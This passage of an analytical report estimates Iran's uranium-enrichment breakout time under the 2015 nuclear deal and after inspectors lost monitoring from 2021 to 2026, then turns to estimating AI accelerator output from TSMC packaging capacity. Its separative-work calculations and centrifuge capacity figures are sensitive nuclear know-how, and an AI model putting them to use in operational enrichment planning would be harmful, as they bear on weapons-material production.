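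The target developed during the talks, when most estimates put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Robert Einhorn, who had left the US State Department in 2013, proposed a minimum of 6 to 12 months and thought this would leave Iran "a few thousand" IR-1s, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that the administration would seek a breakout time of more than a year. The United States first proposed 1,500 IR-1s, according to a February 2015 critique by FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank. Iran wanted to keep many more, so negotiators also had to restrict its stock of enriched uranium.

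The table compares Iran's programme in November 2013 with the terms of the deal. The first comes from *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, and the second from the European External Action Service's *Annex I*.

| | November 2013 | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1s installed | 18,472 | 6,104 | 10 years at Natanz, 15 at Fordow |
| IR-2ms installed for production | 1,008 | None | 10 years |
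| Uranium enriched up to 5% (kg of UF6) | 7,154 | 300, at no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Uranium enriched to near 20% (kg of UF6) | 196 | None | 15 years |

Of the 6,104 machines, the deal allowed Iran to use 5,060 to enrich uranium at Natanz, in no more than 30 cascades. The other 1,044 stayed at Fordow, where the deal banned uranium for 15 years.

### Rebuilding the one-year figure

The 300 kg of hexafluoride contains 202.8 kg of uranium. With tails of 0.4 percent, enriching each kilogram to 3.67 percent takes 3.91 SWU, so the stock saves Iran about 793 of the 4,734 SWU it would need to make a significant quantity from natural uranium, leaving 3,941 SWU. The parties agreed to use a rate of 1.0 SWU a year for each IR-1. At that rate, 5,060 machines would take 9.3 months to do the remaining work.

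The official estimate is longer because, according to *Uranium*, it used the observed performance of the IR-1 and the existing cascades at Natanz, which were not built to make highly enriched uranium. The blog post *Coming Up Short* reaches a similar result. In its simple model, Iran takes seven months to accumulate 1,000 kg of 3.67 percent uranium and just under two more to enrich it to 90 percent. Time spent rearranging the cascades brings the total closer to a year. The model counts the 300 kg as uranium, although the limit refers to hexafluoride, and correcting this would add about three weeks.

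The next table shows how the 9.3-month result changes under different assumptions. All the times are for an ideal cascade, so the differences between them matter more than the times themselves.

| Assumptions | Months |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s at 1.0 SWU, 300 kg of stock | 9.3 |
| Rate of 0.66 SWU | 14.2 |
| Rate of 0.9 SWU | 10.4 |
| Rate of 1.3 SWU | 7.2 |
| No stock | 11.2 |
| Stock of 1,000 kg | 5.0 |
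| Two cascades of stored IR-1s reinstalled each month | 7.5 |
| The same, plus 1,008 stored IR-2ms reinstalled over three months | 5.5 |

During the talks, Washington assumed a rate of 0.9 to 1.0 SWU per machine and Tehran assumed 0.66, according to *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015). The lower rate helped Iran's case because Iran could have kept about 7,700 machines within the same total capacity.

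Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, and Simon Henderson worried that the true rate was higher than either figure. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, had said in 2014 that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs". They took his figure to refer to uranium hexafluoride, converted it to 1.3 SWU in uranium and estimated a breakout time of seven or eight months. But Salehi had given 2 as a ceiling, and the highest yearly average in the Natanz inventories from 2008 to 2011 was 0.85. Scaling the official one-year breakout time to 1.3 SWU would give 8.3 to 9.2 months rather than seven or eight. Heinonen and Henderson were probably comparing a time for an ideal cascade with an official one that already allowed for losses.

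Iran's past output suggested a lower rate than the American one. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the Senate that, judging by past performance, about 5,000 IR-1s would make some 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month. With tails of 0.4 percent, that is about 0.63 SWU per machine a year, close to Tehran's figure. The American rate therefore allowed for some improvement in the machines.

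Albright was more concerned about the stock. If Iran made 100 kg a month, it would have to dilute or export that much every month to stay under 300 kg. Each extra 100 kg would shorten the ideal breakout time by about 19 days. FPRI thought Iran might begin a breakout by pretending to have trouble with conversion or transport, so that the stock could grow before anyone was sure of its intentions. FPRI preferred a lower limit on machines, because Iran would then have to install more of them to shorten its breakout time, which is harder to pass off as an accident.

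### The machines in storage

The deal let Iran store the centrifuges it removed, about 12,400 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms, instead of destroying them. The breakout time therefore depended on how quickly Iran could reinstall them. Albright and Burkhard calculated a breakout time of 12.4 months under the deal's limits if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, as the US Energy Department assumed. If Iran also reinstalled the IR-2ms, the time fell to seven or eight months. They considered this more likely because the IR-2m was among Iran's best machines. They write that senior Energy Department officials acknowledged the IR-1-only assumption to one of them, but that the deal's advocates did not discuss it publicly.

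Other critics expected Iran to move faster. A Belfer Center brief noted that Iran had kept the piping, cooling systems and electronics along with the machines, and judged it plausible that Iran could restart everything within 45 days, as Salehi had warned. Iran would need four to five months with the roughly 9,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms that the brief cited, and three months or less with 15,000 IR-1s.

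Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* countered the 45-day claim with Iran's own installation record. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year, and hasty installation tends to break machines. Restoring all 13,400 stored machines in 45 days would mean installing about 8,900 a month, nearly eighteen times the faster of those rates. If Iran installed 500 IR-1s a month, the ideal time in the table would fall from 9.3 months to 7.0. Iran's record makes the 45-day claim hard to believe, but it does not justify leaving out the IR-2ms, because there were only six cascades of them and Iran had already installed them once.

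Nobody outside Iran knew how many more IR-2ms existed. Iran had prepared a hall at Natanz for eighteen cascades of them, about 3,000 machines, but had installed only six cascades. Albright and Burkhard thought it illogical that Iran would have stopped making the machines while preparing the hall, and wrote in 2020 that the question was still open. They estimated that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, supplied with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere, would need about three months to make the material for one bomb. Before the deal, Heinonen had argued in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that inspectors needed to establish the total number and location of Iran's centrifuges as a baseline.

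A second commentary from the Belfer Center changed other assumptions and cut the breakout estimate from twelve months to four or less. It halved the uranium needed for a bomb, to 13 kg, and assumed that Iran would convert a sixth of its near-20 percent uranium from solid back to gas. The deal addressed the second assumption by requiring Iran to export that uranium, dilute it or make it into reactor fuel. By January 2016 Iran had irradiated all the fuel it had made this way, which makes the uranium much harder to recover. But the deal could not settle how much uranium a bomb needs. A requirement of 13 kg would cut the ideal time by more than half, because the 300 kg stock saves the same amount of work whatever the size of the bomb, and so covers a larger share of the work for a small one.

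Defenders of the deal replied that attempting a breakout would be a large risk for Iran. *Uranium* argued that the IAEA would quickly detect one at declared plants, and that Iran could not count on a precise timetable for a process it had never practised. The US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, still put the breakout time at about a year in January 2019.

A limit on machines delays breakout less if the state learns to build and install better ones. When governments were discussing a return to the deal, JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, estimated a breakout time of 6.5 months under its terms, although the steps it listed add up to about six. It allowed just three weeks for reinstalling equipment. *Coming Up Short* applies the original limits to a state that can install six cascades of 6-SWU machines a month, as it estimates Iran now can, and gets a breakout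 time of four to five months.

### Agreeing on a rate

Heinonen and Henderson wanted the deal to limit the number of machines and also cap Natanz at 5,000 SWU a year. For the first ten years, the negotiators limited only the number and type of machines and how Iran connected them. But they agreed on how to measure performance later, when Iran would replace its IR-1s with better models.

The European External Action Service's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) sets the IR-1 at 1.0 SWU a year, measured in uranium, "based on historic experience". For the IR-2m and IR-4 it requires a test:

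1. The IAEA picks a cascade at random and checks that every machine in it is working.
2. Iran feeds it natural uranium at a constant rate for nine hours so that the flow settles.
3. Iran collects all the product and tails for the next three hours, and both sides weigh them.
4. Each side analyses half of the samples, the IAEA in its own laboratory.
5. They repeat the test with 15 percent more feed and 15 percent less, and then run the whole set again.

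The official rate is the average of the two results at the normal feed rate. The separative work is calculated from a material balance, as in the Natanz disputes, but over three hours instead of a year. Because every machine has to be working, the test measures what a cascade can do without the breakdowns and idle time that a yearly average would include. The test result is the safer figure for limiting capacity, since a state preparing to break out would try to get its cascades running well.

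The result would determine how many machines Iran could install in years 11 to 13. The Institute's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes the rule from an enrichment plan that the parties kept secret until the Associated Press obtained it. Iran could have 3,500 IR-4s if the model achieved 3.6 SWU or less, and 2,500 if it achieved 5 SWU or more. Between those values, the number fell as the rate rose. At both 3.6 and 5 SWU, the total came to about 12,500 SWU a year. Above 5 SWU, the limit stayed at 2,500 machines, so Iran stood to gain from making them spin faster. At 6 SWU, they would do 15,000 SWU a year.

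Iran could also have gained by doing badly on the test. Machines that tested at 3.6 SWU a year each but could produce 5 would have given it 17,500 SWU a year. To limit this, the negotiators had the IAEA choose the cascade, required the configuration Iran used for production, and had the measurements repeated every eight months.

The plan also shows how long the one-year breakout estimate was meant to last. It let Iran's enrichment capacity grow by a factor of about two and a half in years 11 to 13, although the Arms Control Association had written that the limits for those years would keep capacity the same. The Institute added two cascades of newer machines to its calculation and got a threefold increase. It then divided twelve months by three to estimate a breakout time of four months at the end of year 13.

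The IR-1 had a fixed rating. *Uranium* expected the performance procedure to catch any significant improvement in the IR-1, but the procedure required measurements only of the IR-2m and IR-4. Such an improvement would instead have shown up in the plant's output, which inspectors continued to verify.

### Counting the parts and watching the machine tools

Limits on installed centrifuges achieve little if a state can build more elsewhere. The deal therefore also covered centrifuges in storage, the parts for new ones and the machines that make those parts.

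Iran moved the surplus centrifuges to a hall at Natanz, along with pipework, valves and the frequency inverters that control their speed. The IAEA was to monitor the hall continuously for 15 years. Iran could take out an IR-1 only to replace one that had failed, after inspectors confirmed the failure. For ten years, it could build new IR-1s only if the spare stock fell to 500, and no faster than machines were failing. If a tenth of the 5,060 machines failed every year, the spares would have lasted more than twenty years.

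The negotiators chose rotor tubes and bellows as the parts to count. The rotor is the part of a centrifuge that spins, and bellows are flexible joints between its tubes. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so a complete count of tubes gives an upper limit on how many centrifuges a state can assemble. An IR-1, for example, has four rotor tubes, so 4,000 tubes are enough for at most 1,000 machines.

Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and report any changes. Inspectors could count and number these parts. Iran also had to declare every site and piece of equipment used to make them. The annex names flow-forming machines, which press metal into thin tubes; filament-winding machines, which wind tubes from fibre; and mandrels, the cores on which both machines form the tubes. The IAEA could monitor this equipment continuously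 to verify that Iran used it only for permitted centrifuges. These measures were to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit of 5,060 centrifuges.

On the day the deal took effect, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had handed over the inventory, and that inspectors had been able to verify it and could monitor all the declared equipment. An IAEA report from May 2016 shows how closely they followed the parts. Iran had stopped making rotor tubes by 7 March, told the agency on 2 May that it intended to resume, and had not done so by 22 May. Inspectors recorded the transfer of two rotors from storage to a workshop for testing. Iran had not withdrawn any of its spare IR-1s to replace failed ones. The agency estimated that all its work under the deal, along with the wider inspections Iran had accepted, would cost €9.2 million a year.

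Item counting can show that nothing has left a declared inventory, but not that the inventory was complete. If Iran had hidden IR-2m rotors before 2016, the numbering would not have revealed them. Inspectors could ask to visit an undeclared site, but the procedure allowed 14 days for talks with Iran, 7 for the commission overseeing the deal and 3 for Iran to comply. Albright told the Senate that Iran could probably move and disguise a small centrifuge factory within those 24 days. A large enrichment plant would be harder to conceal, partly because uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find in samples, whereas a workshop that makes rotors need not handle any uranium.

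The wording of the production limit also left room for argument, because it required Iran's output of centrifuges and parts to be "consistent" with the needs of its enrichment plan. The Institute reported in August 2016 that Iran appeared to be making, or trying to make, more components than it needed for replacements. Iran had little apparent need for the extra parts, since it had more than 12,000 spare IR-1s in storage. A reserve of parts would shorten a breakout without breaking the limit on installed machines.

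Outside analysts could not use the inventory in their own estimates. FDD (2016), another Washington think tank critical of the deal, complained that the IAEA's reports gave neither the numbers nor the types of rotors and bellows. The inventory also had to be updated to stay accurate. Monitoring lapsed in 2021, and two years later the head of the IAEA was talking about establishing "a new baseline", according to Crisis Group.

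### Is breakout time worth measuring?

Even a perfect inventory would only have helped to estimate how fast Iran could make enough uranium for one bomb. In the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson argue that such estimates can mislead. Former US officials thought building the weapon could take about a year after the uranium was ready. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 gave six months for the uranium and about two years for a bomb.

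Breakout time also measures a state's capability rather than its intentions. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits, and by June 2020 estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Yet the State Department judged that Iran was not working on a weapon. Davenport and Masterson worry that focusing on when Iran would have enough uranium for a bomb makes one seem inevitable and could be used to justify a military strike.

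FPRI, which wanted a stricter deal, also thought the one-year target meant little. It argued that a state with enough uranium for one bomb would use it all in a test, so it would need enough for two or three before it had a deterrent. Bombing the plants would take only a few weeks, and FPRI doubted that diplomacy could work once Iran had started a breakout. It quoted Gary Samore, a former White House official, as saying the administration needed the one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* defended the deal but accepted that reasonable people could disagree about whether to base policy on the risk of a breakout.

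The main argument for using breakout time anyway is that outsiders can observe uranium production better than any other part of a weapons programme. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) calls uranium production "the long pole in the tent". Albright and Burkhard point out that Iran would probably build the weapon itself at secret sites, where some of the work might already have gone on for years. Other countries might learn of the work only when Iran tested a bomb. Albright and Burkhard treat breakout time as a realistic worst case because nobody can assign probabilities to everything Iran might do.

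Analysts can also compare a breakout time with the time other countries need to respond. Heinonen estimated that if Iran tried to hide a violation, environmental samples would take at least two months and follow-up work another month. A two-month breakout would be over by then, but a twelve-month one would leave other countries about nine months to act.

The measure is also more reliable for comparing two sets of limits than for predicting a date. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives a breakout time of 2.2 months just before the deal took effect and 12.4 months under it. Ideal-cascade arithmetic, with the same assumption about reinstalling IR-1s, gives about 1.2 and 7.5 months. The calculator's times are 65 to 85 percent longer, but by both methods the deal made a breakout take roughly six times as long.

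## Iran from 2021 to 2026: losing the count of machines

In February 2020, Albright and Burkhard estimated Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months, the middle of their range. By September 2022, the Institute's estimate was zero (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022, *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*). Iran had more centrifuges by then, but the estimate would have been zero even with far fewer, because Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for a bomb. Over the same period, inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

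### From 60 percent to 90

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. Going from there to 90 percent raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 only sixfold, from 1.5 to 9, compared with more than 1,200-fold from natural uranium. With such rich feed, operators can also stop early and leave 20 percent uranium-235 in the tails, which they can keep and enrich again later. Each kilogram of product then takes 1.75 kg of feed and leaves 0.75 kg of tails:

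Separative work per kg = V(0.90) + 0.75 × V(0.20) − 1.75 × V(0.60) = 1.758 + 0.624 − 0.142 = 2.24 SWU

The table compares this with natural uranium. The last column assumes ideal cascades and a capacity of 16,586 SWU a year, the Institute's estimate for Iran in September 2022.

| Starting material | Tails | SWU per kg at 90% | SWU for one significant quantity | Starting uranium needed | Time at 16,586 SWU a year |
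|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.4% | 170.4 | 4,734 | 8,000 kg | 104 days |
| 60% | 0.4% | 4.4 | 122 | 42 kg | 2.7 days |
| 60% | 20% | 2.2 | 62 | 49 kg | 1.4 days |

The work left after 60 percent is between 1 and 3 percent of the work from natural uranium, depending on the tails.

The 60 percent stock also made the 2011 argument about single passes much less important, because a sixfold increase is close to what Natanz's cascades achieved in normal operation. By 2022 Iran was enriching from just under 5 percent to nearly 60 percent in single cascades, about a thirtyfold increase and not far below the 37-fold one Jones had assumed. Only 2.2 percent of the feed came out as 60 percent product, and the cascades used IR-4s and IR-6s, so this does not show that Jones was right about the IR-1s of 2011.

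### A breakout time of zero

Albright and colleagues calculated the 16,586 SWU from 9,876 machines that were enriching uranium, after lowering their rating for the IR-6 to 3.6 SWU. They assumed Iran would use only two cascades at the Natanz pilot plant for the last step, each with up to 164 machines and an output of about 600 SWU a year, and would need a few weeks. An ideal-cascade calculation gives 19 days for a significant quantity.

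The estimate of zero comes from changing what counts as enough material for a bomb. Breakout time had meant the time needed to make weapon-grade uranium, but a bomb can also use uranium enriched to 60 percent. Albright and colleagues considered about 40 kg of it more than enough, and Iran had 55.6 kg. The IAEA's significant quantity gives a similar threshold of 41.7 kg (25 kg of uranium-235 divided by 0.6). Iran passed that threshold between March and May 2022, when its stock grew from 33.2 to 43.1 kg. From then on, no separative work remained, so the number of machines and their ratings no longer affected the estimate.

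A state might still prefer to enrich further. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) thought Iran was unlikely to build a bomb from 60 percent uranium, because the weapon would be larger and heavier and reaching 90 percent would take so little time. By the older definition, breakout time in 2022 was a few weeks rather than zero. That was still short for inspectors, since the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026).

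Enrichment capacity still affected how many bombs Iran could make. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could have enough material for three bombs within a month, a fourth by the end of the second month and a fifth within four months. By then it would have used up its uranium enriched to 5 percent, and a sixth would take several more months because Iran would have to start from natural uranium.

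Even so, total capacity was a poor guide to how fast the most important stock, uranium enriched to 60 percent, was growing. In the summer of 2022 the two pilot-plant cascades, with around 3 percent of the machines then enriching, produced all of Iran's 60 percent uranium, about 3.9 kg a month. In November 2024 Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The IAEA estimated that the stock had reached 440.9 kg by 13 June 2025. With 20 percent tails, that would yield about 252 kg of weapon-grade uranium, or nine significant quantities. Enriching the whole stock to weapon grade would take 564 SWU, less than one of the pilot-plant cascades could do in a year.

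### Losing sight of the workshops

The 2015 deal's inventory of centrifuge parts was reliable only while inspectors could check every change to it, which they call continuity of knowledge. They lost it in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Iran stops declaring its rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors. The IAEA's cameras keep recording, but Iran keeps the recordings. |
| June 2021 to January 2022 | Monitoring lapses at the Karaj centrifuge workshop, the site of an alleged drone attack. |
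| April 2022 | Inspectors learn that Iran has moved Karaj's machines for making tubes and bellows to Natanz. |
| June 2022 | Iran has 27 cameras and other monitoring devices removed. |
| May 2023 | A few cameras return to the centrifuge workshops, but inspectors still cannot see the recordings. |

Until June 2022, inspectors could hope to recover most of the missing information by watching the recordings later. Once the cameras were gone, they would have had to rely on Iran's own records of subsequent activity. The IAEA warned that even if Iran handed over everything and the data proved accurate, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming the number of centrifuges. Albright and colleagues noted that inspectors would also have about eighteen months of footage to examine.

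Two other gaps made the total harder to reconstruct. Inspectors did not know how much carbon fibre Iran was using from supplies they had never monitored, so they could not use the material to estimate how many rotors it made. They also did not know how many IR-1s and IR-2ms Iran had taken out of storage, so they could not tell whether a new cascade at Natanz contained newly built machines, which would raise the national total, or old ones from storage.

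The IAEA could still count the centrifuges installed at Iran's declared enrichment plants, because inspectors continued to visit them. But the agency could learn little from that count about machines elsewhere. According to Iran Watch, France, Germany and the United Kingdom stated in June 2024 that the agency did not know how many centrifuges Iran had or where they were.

Even a short gap in monitoring could matter. Between February 2021 and May 2025, the number of IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s at declared plants grew by about 13,345, or about 260 a month. Some of the IR-2ms may have come from storage, but if all of the machines were new, Iran could build enough for a cascade of 174 in three weeks. One such cascade could enrich a significant quantity of uranium from 60 to 90 percent in a little over five weeks. In 2015, an extra cascade would have made little difference because a breakout needed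 thousands of IR-1s.

### The strikes of June 2025

The last count of installed machines dates from late May 2025, shortly before Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran Watch's table adds up to about 21,950 installed centrifuges, of which about 18,000 were enriching uranium. Many of these figures are estimates. For most of the advanced machines at the main Natanz plant, Iran Watch multiplied the number of cascades by an average of 166 or 174 machines per cascade.

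Lincy and Milhollin estimated that the machines enriching at the main Natanz plant and Fordow had a capacity of about 47,200 SWU a year, nearly three times the Institute's figure for 2022. They rated the IR-6 at 6.6 SWU a year, and using the Institute's rating of 3.6 would lower their total by 11 percent.

Estimates of what survived differ far more. In September 2025 the Institute said that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is almost exactly the number installed before the strikes, so the estimate in effect assumes that every known machine was lost. No inspector has entered the plants to check.

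Iran Watch thought some machines might be salvageable. A spinning centrifuge can break if the power fails or a nearby explosion shakes it, but an installed but idle one is less vulnerable. Iran had 3,930 idle IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s at the end of May. If it could recover three quarters of them, it could equip a plant about the size of Fordow.

Iran Watch also considered machines that inspectors had never seen. If Iran had made 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than it installed after February 2021, it would have 1,334 in reserve. The 10 percent is an assumption, and the reserve would double if the true figure were 20 percent. The estimate also leaves out any surplus IR-2ms from before the 2015 deal. Iran may have moved equipment too. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them later.

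The next table shows the capacity under each of these possibilities and the time it would take to produce one significant quantity. The capacities are based on the Institute's averages for machines in a cascade, and the times assume ideal cascades that are already installed.

| Machines available | Number | SWU a year | From 60% uranium | From natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No further enrichment | No enrichment |
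| One hidden cascade | 164 | 600 | 38 days | 7.9 years |
| Reserve of 10% | 1,334 | 4,700 | 5 days | 12 months |
| Reserve of 10% and all the idle machines | 5,264 | 18,400 | 1.2 days | 3.1 months |

The capacity in the last row is greater than that of all the machines enriching in September 2022. Iran Watch's higher ratings would add nearly 30 percent to the capacities in the last two rows, but the number of machines matters much more. Analysts had a fairly good count in 2009 and argued about the rate per machine, whereas after the strikes they had usable rates but no count.

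Official assessments also differed. US officials said the strikes had set the programme back by around two years, while a leaked report from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. Neither estimate can be converted directly into a number of surviving machines, because the length of the delay also depends on access to the uranium, the workshops and the people who run them.

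### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the day before the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had arranged to visit it the next day but cancelled when the attacks started, and they have never seen it. The agency told member states on 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

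Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also places it there. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant had come under attack, but not whether it had held any uranium. The agency offered to examine the plant's design at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation if inspectors could not visit the plant. By November, Iran had allowed neither a visit nor the design examination. Analysts therefore have no basis for estimating how many machines the plant holds, or for assuming that it holds none.

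The IAEA has also identified the tunnels as a storage place for uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the 60 percent uranium was there. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not determine its purpose from images.

### War and inspections in 2026

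Inspections partly resumed for a few months after the 2025 strikes. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every declared facility the strikes had spared, except a power plant in early construction. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its verification work. The agency later saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant.

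The Institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) states that strikes hit the centrifuge workshops at Karaj and Kalaye Electric in 2025, and that Karaj came under attack again in 2026. The Institute complained that the IAEA did not report what it had observed at these sites. Damage to known workshops would slow the production of new centrifuges, but it does not show how many Iran had already made.

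A ceasefire took effect in April, and on 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which can veto Security Council action, voted against. Later that month Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, but indirect talks in New York produced no settlement.

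Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran had refused to discuss further inspections while the United States threatened to attack. The IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. In its June report, the agency said it could give no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory or on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

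### What analysts can still estimate

The best starting point is Iran's stock on 13 June 2025. Besides the 440.9 kg at 60 percent, Iran had 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20 percent and 6,024.4 kg to up to 5 percent, all as uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA had directly verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent material, so the 440.9 kg total was accurate to within about 2 percent if the agency's estimate for the rest was roughly right. Nobody outside Iran can say how much of it Iran can reach. Some may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some before the strikes. The Institute names a tunnel built at Natanz in 2007, the nearby Pickaxe Mountain and Fordow as other places where it could be.

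Iran Watch calculated how long secret plants of different sizes would take to make the uranium for five bombs, at 20 kg each:

| Starting material | 3,132 machines | 1,566 machines | 1,044 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 days | 29 days | 45 days |
| 5% | 153 days | 305 days | 473 days |
| Natural uranium | 496 days | 992 days | 1,535 days |

The longest time is about a hundred times the shortest. The number of machines accounts for a factor of three and the starting material for a factor of 35. These minimum times exclude the time needed to build the plant and install the cascades.

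The true range is wider, because Iran Watch assumed at least 1,044 working machines. With no working machines, Iran could still use its 60 percent uranium without enriching it further if it could recover about 42 kg and turn it into metal, so the breakout time could be zero. If Iran could reach none of its enriched uranium and had a single cascade, enriching enough for one significant quantity would take nearly eight years. With neither enriched uranium nor machines, the time would depend on how fast Iran could rebuild its workshops, which inspectors have not been able to monitor since 2021.

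Searching for buildings does not narrow the range much, because an enrichment plant can be small. Iran Watch assumes about one square metre per centrifuge, the spacing at Natanz, so a plant with 1,044 machines would cover about two and a half basketball courts. A single cascade would need about a sixth of that space, and could finish enriching the uranium for one bomb in just over five weeks if Iran supplied it with 60 percent feed. As long as Iran might be able to get to its 60 percent uranium, the breakout time could be anything from zero to a few weeks, even with a good estimate of how many machines survived.

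## Estimating accelerator production from packaging capacity, 2024 to 2026

Nobody publishes a count of TSMC's bonders, so outsiders estimate AI accelerator production from chip companies' quarterly revenue and press reports of how many wafers TSMC can package in a month. The best-documented estimates of this kind are in a dataset that Epoch AI launched with *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The dataset covers the logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging used by Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, and by AMD, Google and Amazon.

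Epoch AI estimates packaging supply from reported capacity and packaging demand mainly from company revenue, without counting packaging machines for either. For demand, it divides revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, adds chips made but not sold, and calculates how many wafers they all needed. The prices are uncertain. For Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000, so the same revenue could mean 27 percent more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

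### From monthly capacity to a year's supply

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses year-end figures from industry analysts. It interpolates linearly between them to estimate capacity for each month, then adds up the monthly figures. The last column of the table applies this method to the midpoint of each range.

| Year-end | Reported capacity (wafers a month) | Middle of range | Supply over the year (wafers) |
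|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | 14,500 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 37,500 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 70,000 | 645,000 |
| 2026, forecast | 90,000 to 110,000 | 100,000 | 1,020,000 |

The 2025 total matches Epoch AI's results, which put Nvidia's share at 377,000 wafers, or 58.5 percent of supply, implying a total of 644,000. For 2024, Nvidia's share was 187,000 wafers, or 53.4 percent, but the implied total of 350,000 is about 12 percent higher than the straight-line estimate.

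The straight line also assumes that TSMC adds capacity evenly. If TSMC had added nothing in the first half of 2025 and everything in the second, the year's supply would have been about 548,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used more than that, about 560,000, so either the expansion began earlier or that estimate is too high.

### Wafers for a million B200s

The number of packages on a wafer depends on the size of the interposer, the layer that carries the chips. Epoch AI estimates the interposer's dimensions from the logic dies and HBM stacks, then works out how many interposers fit on a round wafer 300 mm across. It also allows for the yield, the share of packages that work:

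CoWoS wafers = accelerators / (packages per wafer × yield)

The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² and 192 GB of HBM, according to Epoch AI's study of its manufacturing cost. The memory is in eight stacks, and the method allows 11 by 11 mm for each. If each die measures 26 by 31 mm, the pair takes up 52 by 31 mm, and placing four stacks along each long side makes the interposer about 52 by 53 mm. Sixteen interposers fit on a wafer with a 3 mm margin at the edge, in two rows of five across the middle and a row of three above and below them.

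The cost study puts the yield between 65 and 95 percent. At 95 percent, a million B200s need:

1,000,000 / (16 × 0.95) = 65,800 wafers

At a 65 percent yield they need 96,200, or 46 percent more. The higher yield is more realistic for recent production. Epoch AI notes that a design change had fixed the early problems with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, by late 2024. In May 2026 the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes reported CoWoS yields above 98 percent (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

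Prices give a rough check on the figure of sixteen packages per wafer. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates packaging at $1,100 per chip. Under the components method, a wafer of this type costs $17,000, which divided by $1,100 gives about 15.5 working packages. Sixteen packages at a 95 percent yield would give 15.2.

Nvidia's older H100 needs much less space than the B200. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes it as having one die of 814 mm² and room for six memory stacks. The same layout method puts about 30 H100s on a wafer. At the yields above, 10,000 wafers could become roughly 290,000 H100s or 150,000 B200s, so an analyst needs to know which chips TSMC is packaging as well as its packaging capacity.

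### Chips packaged but not sold

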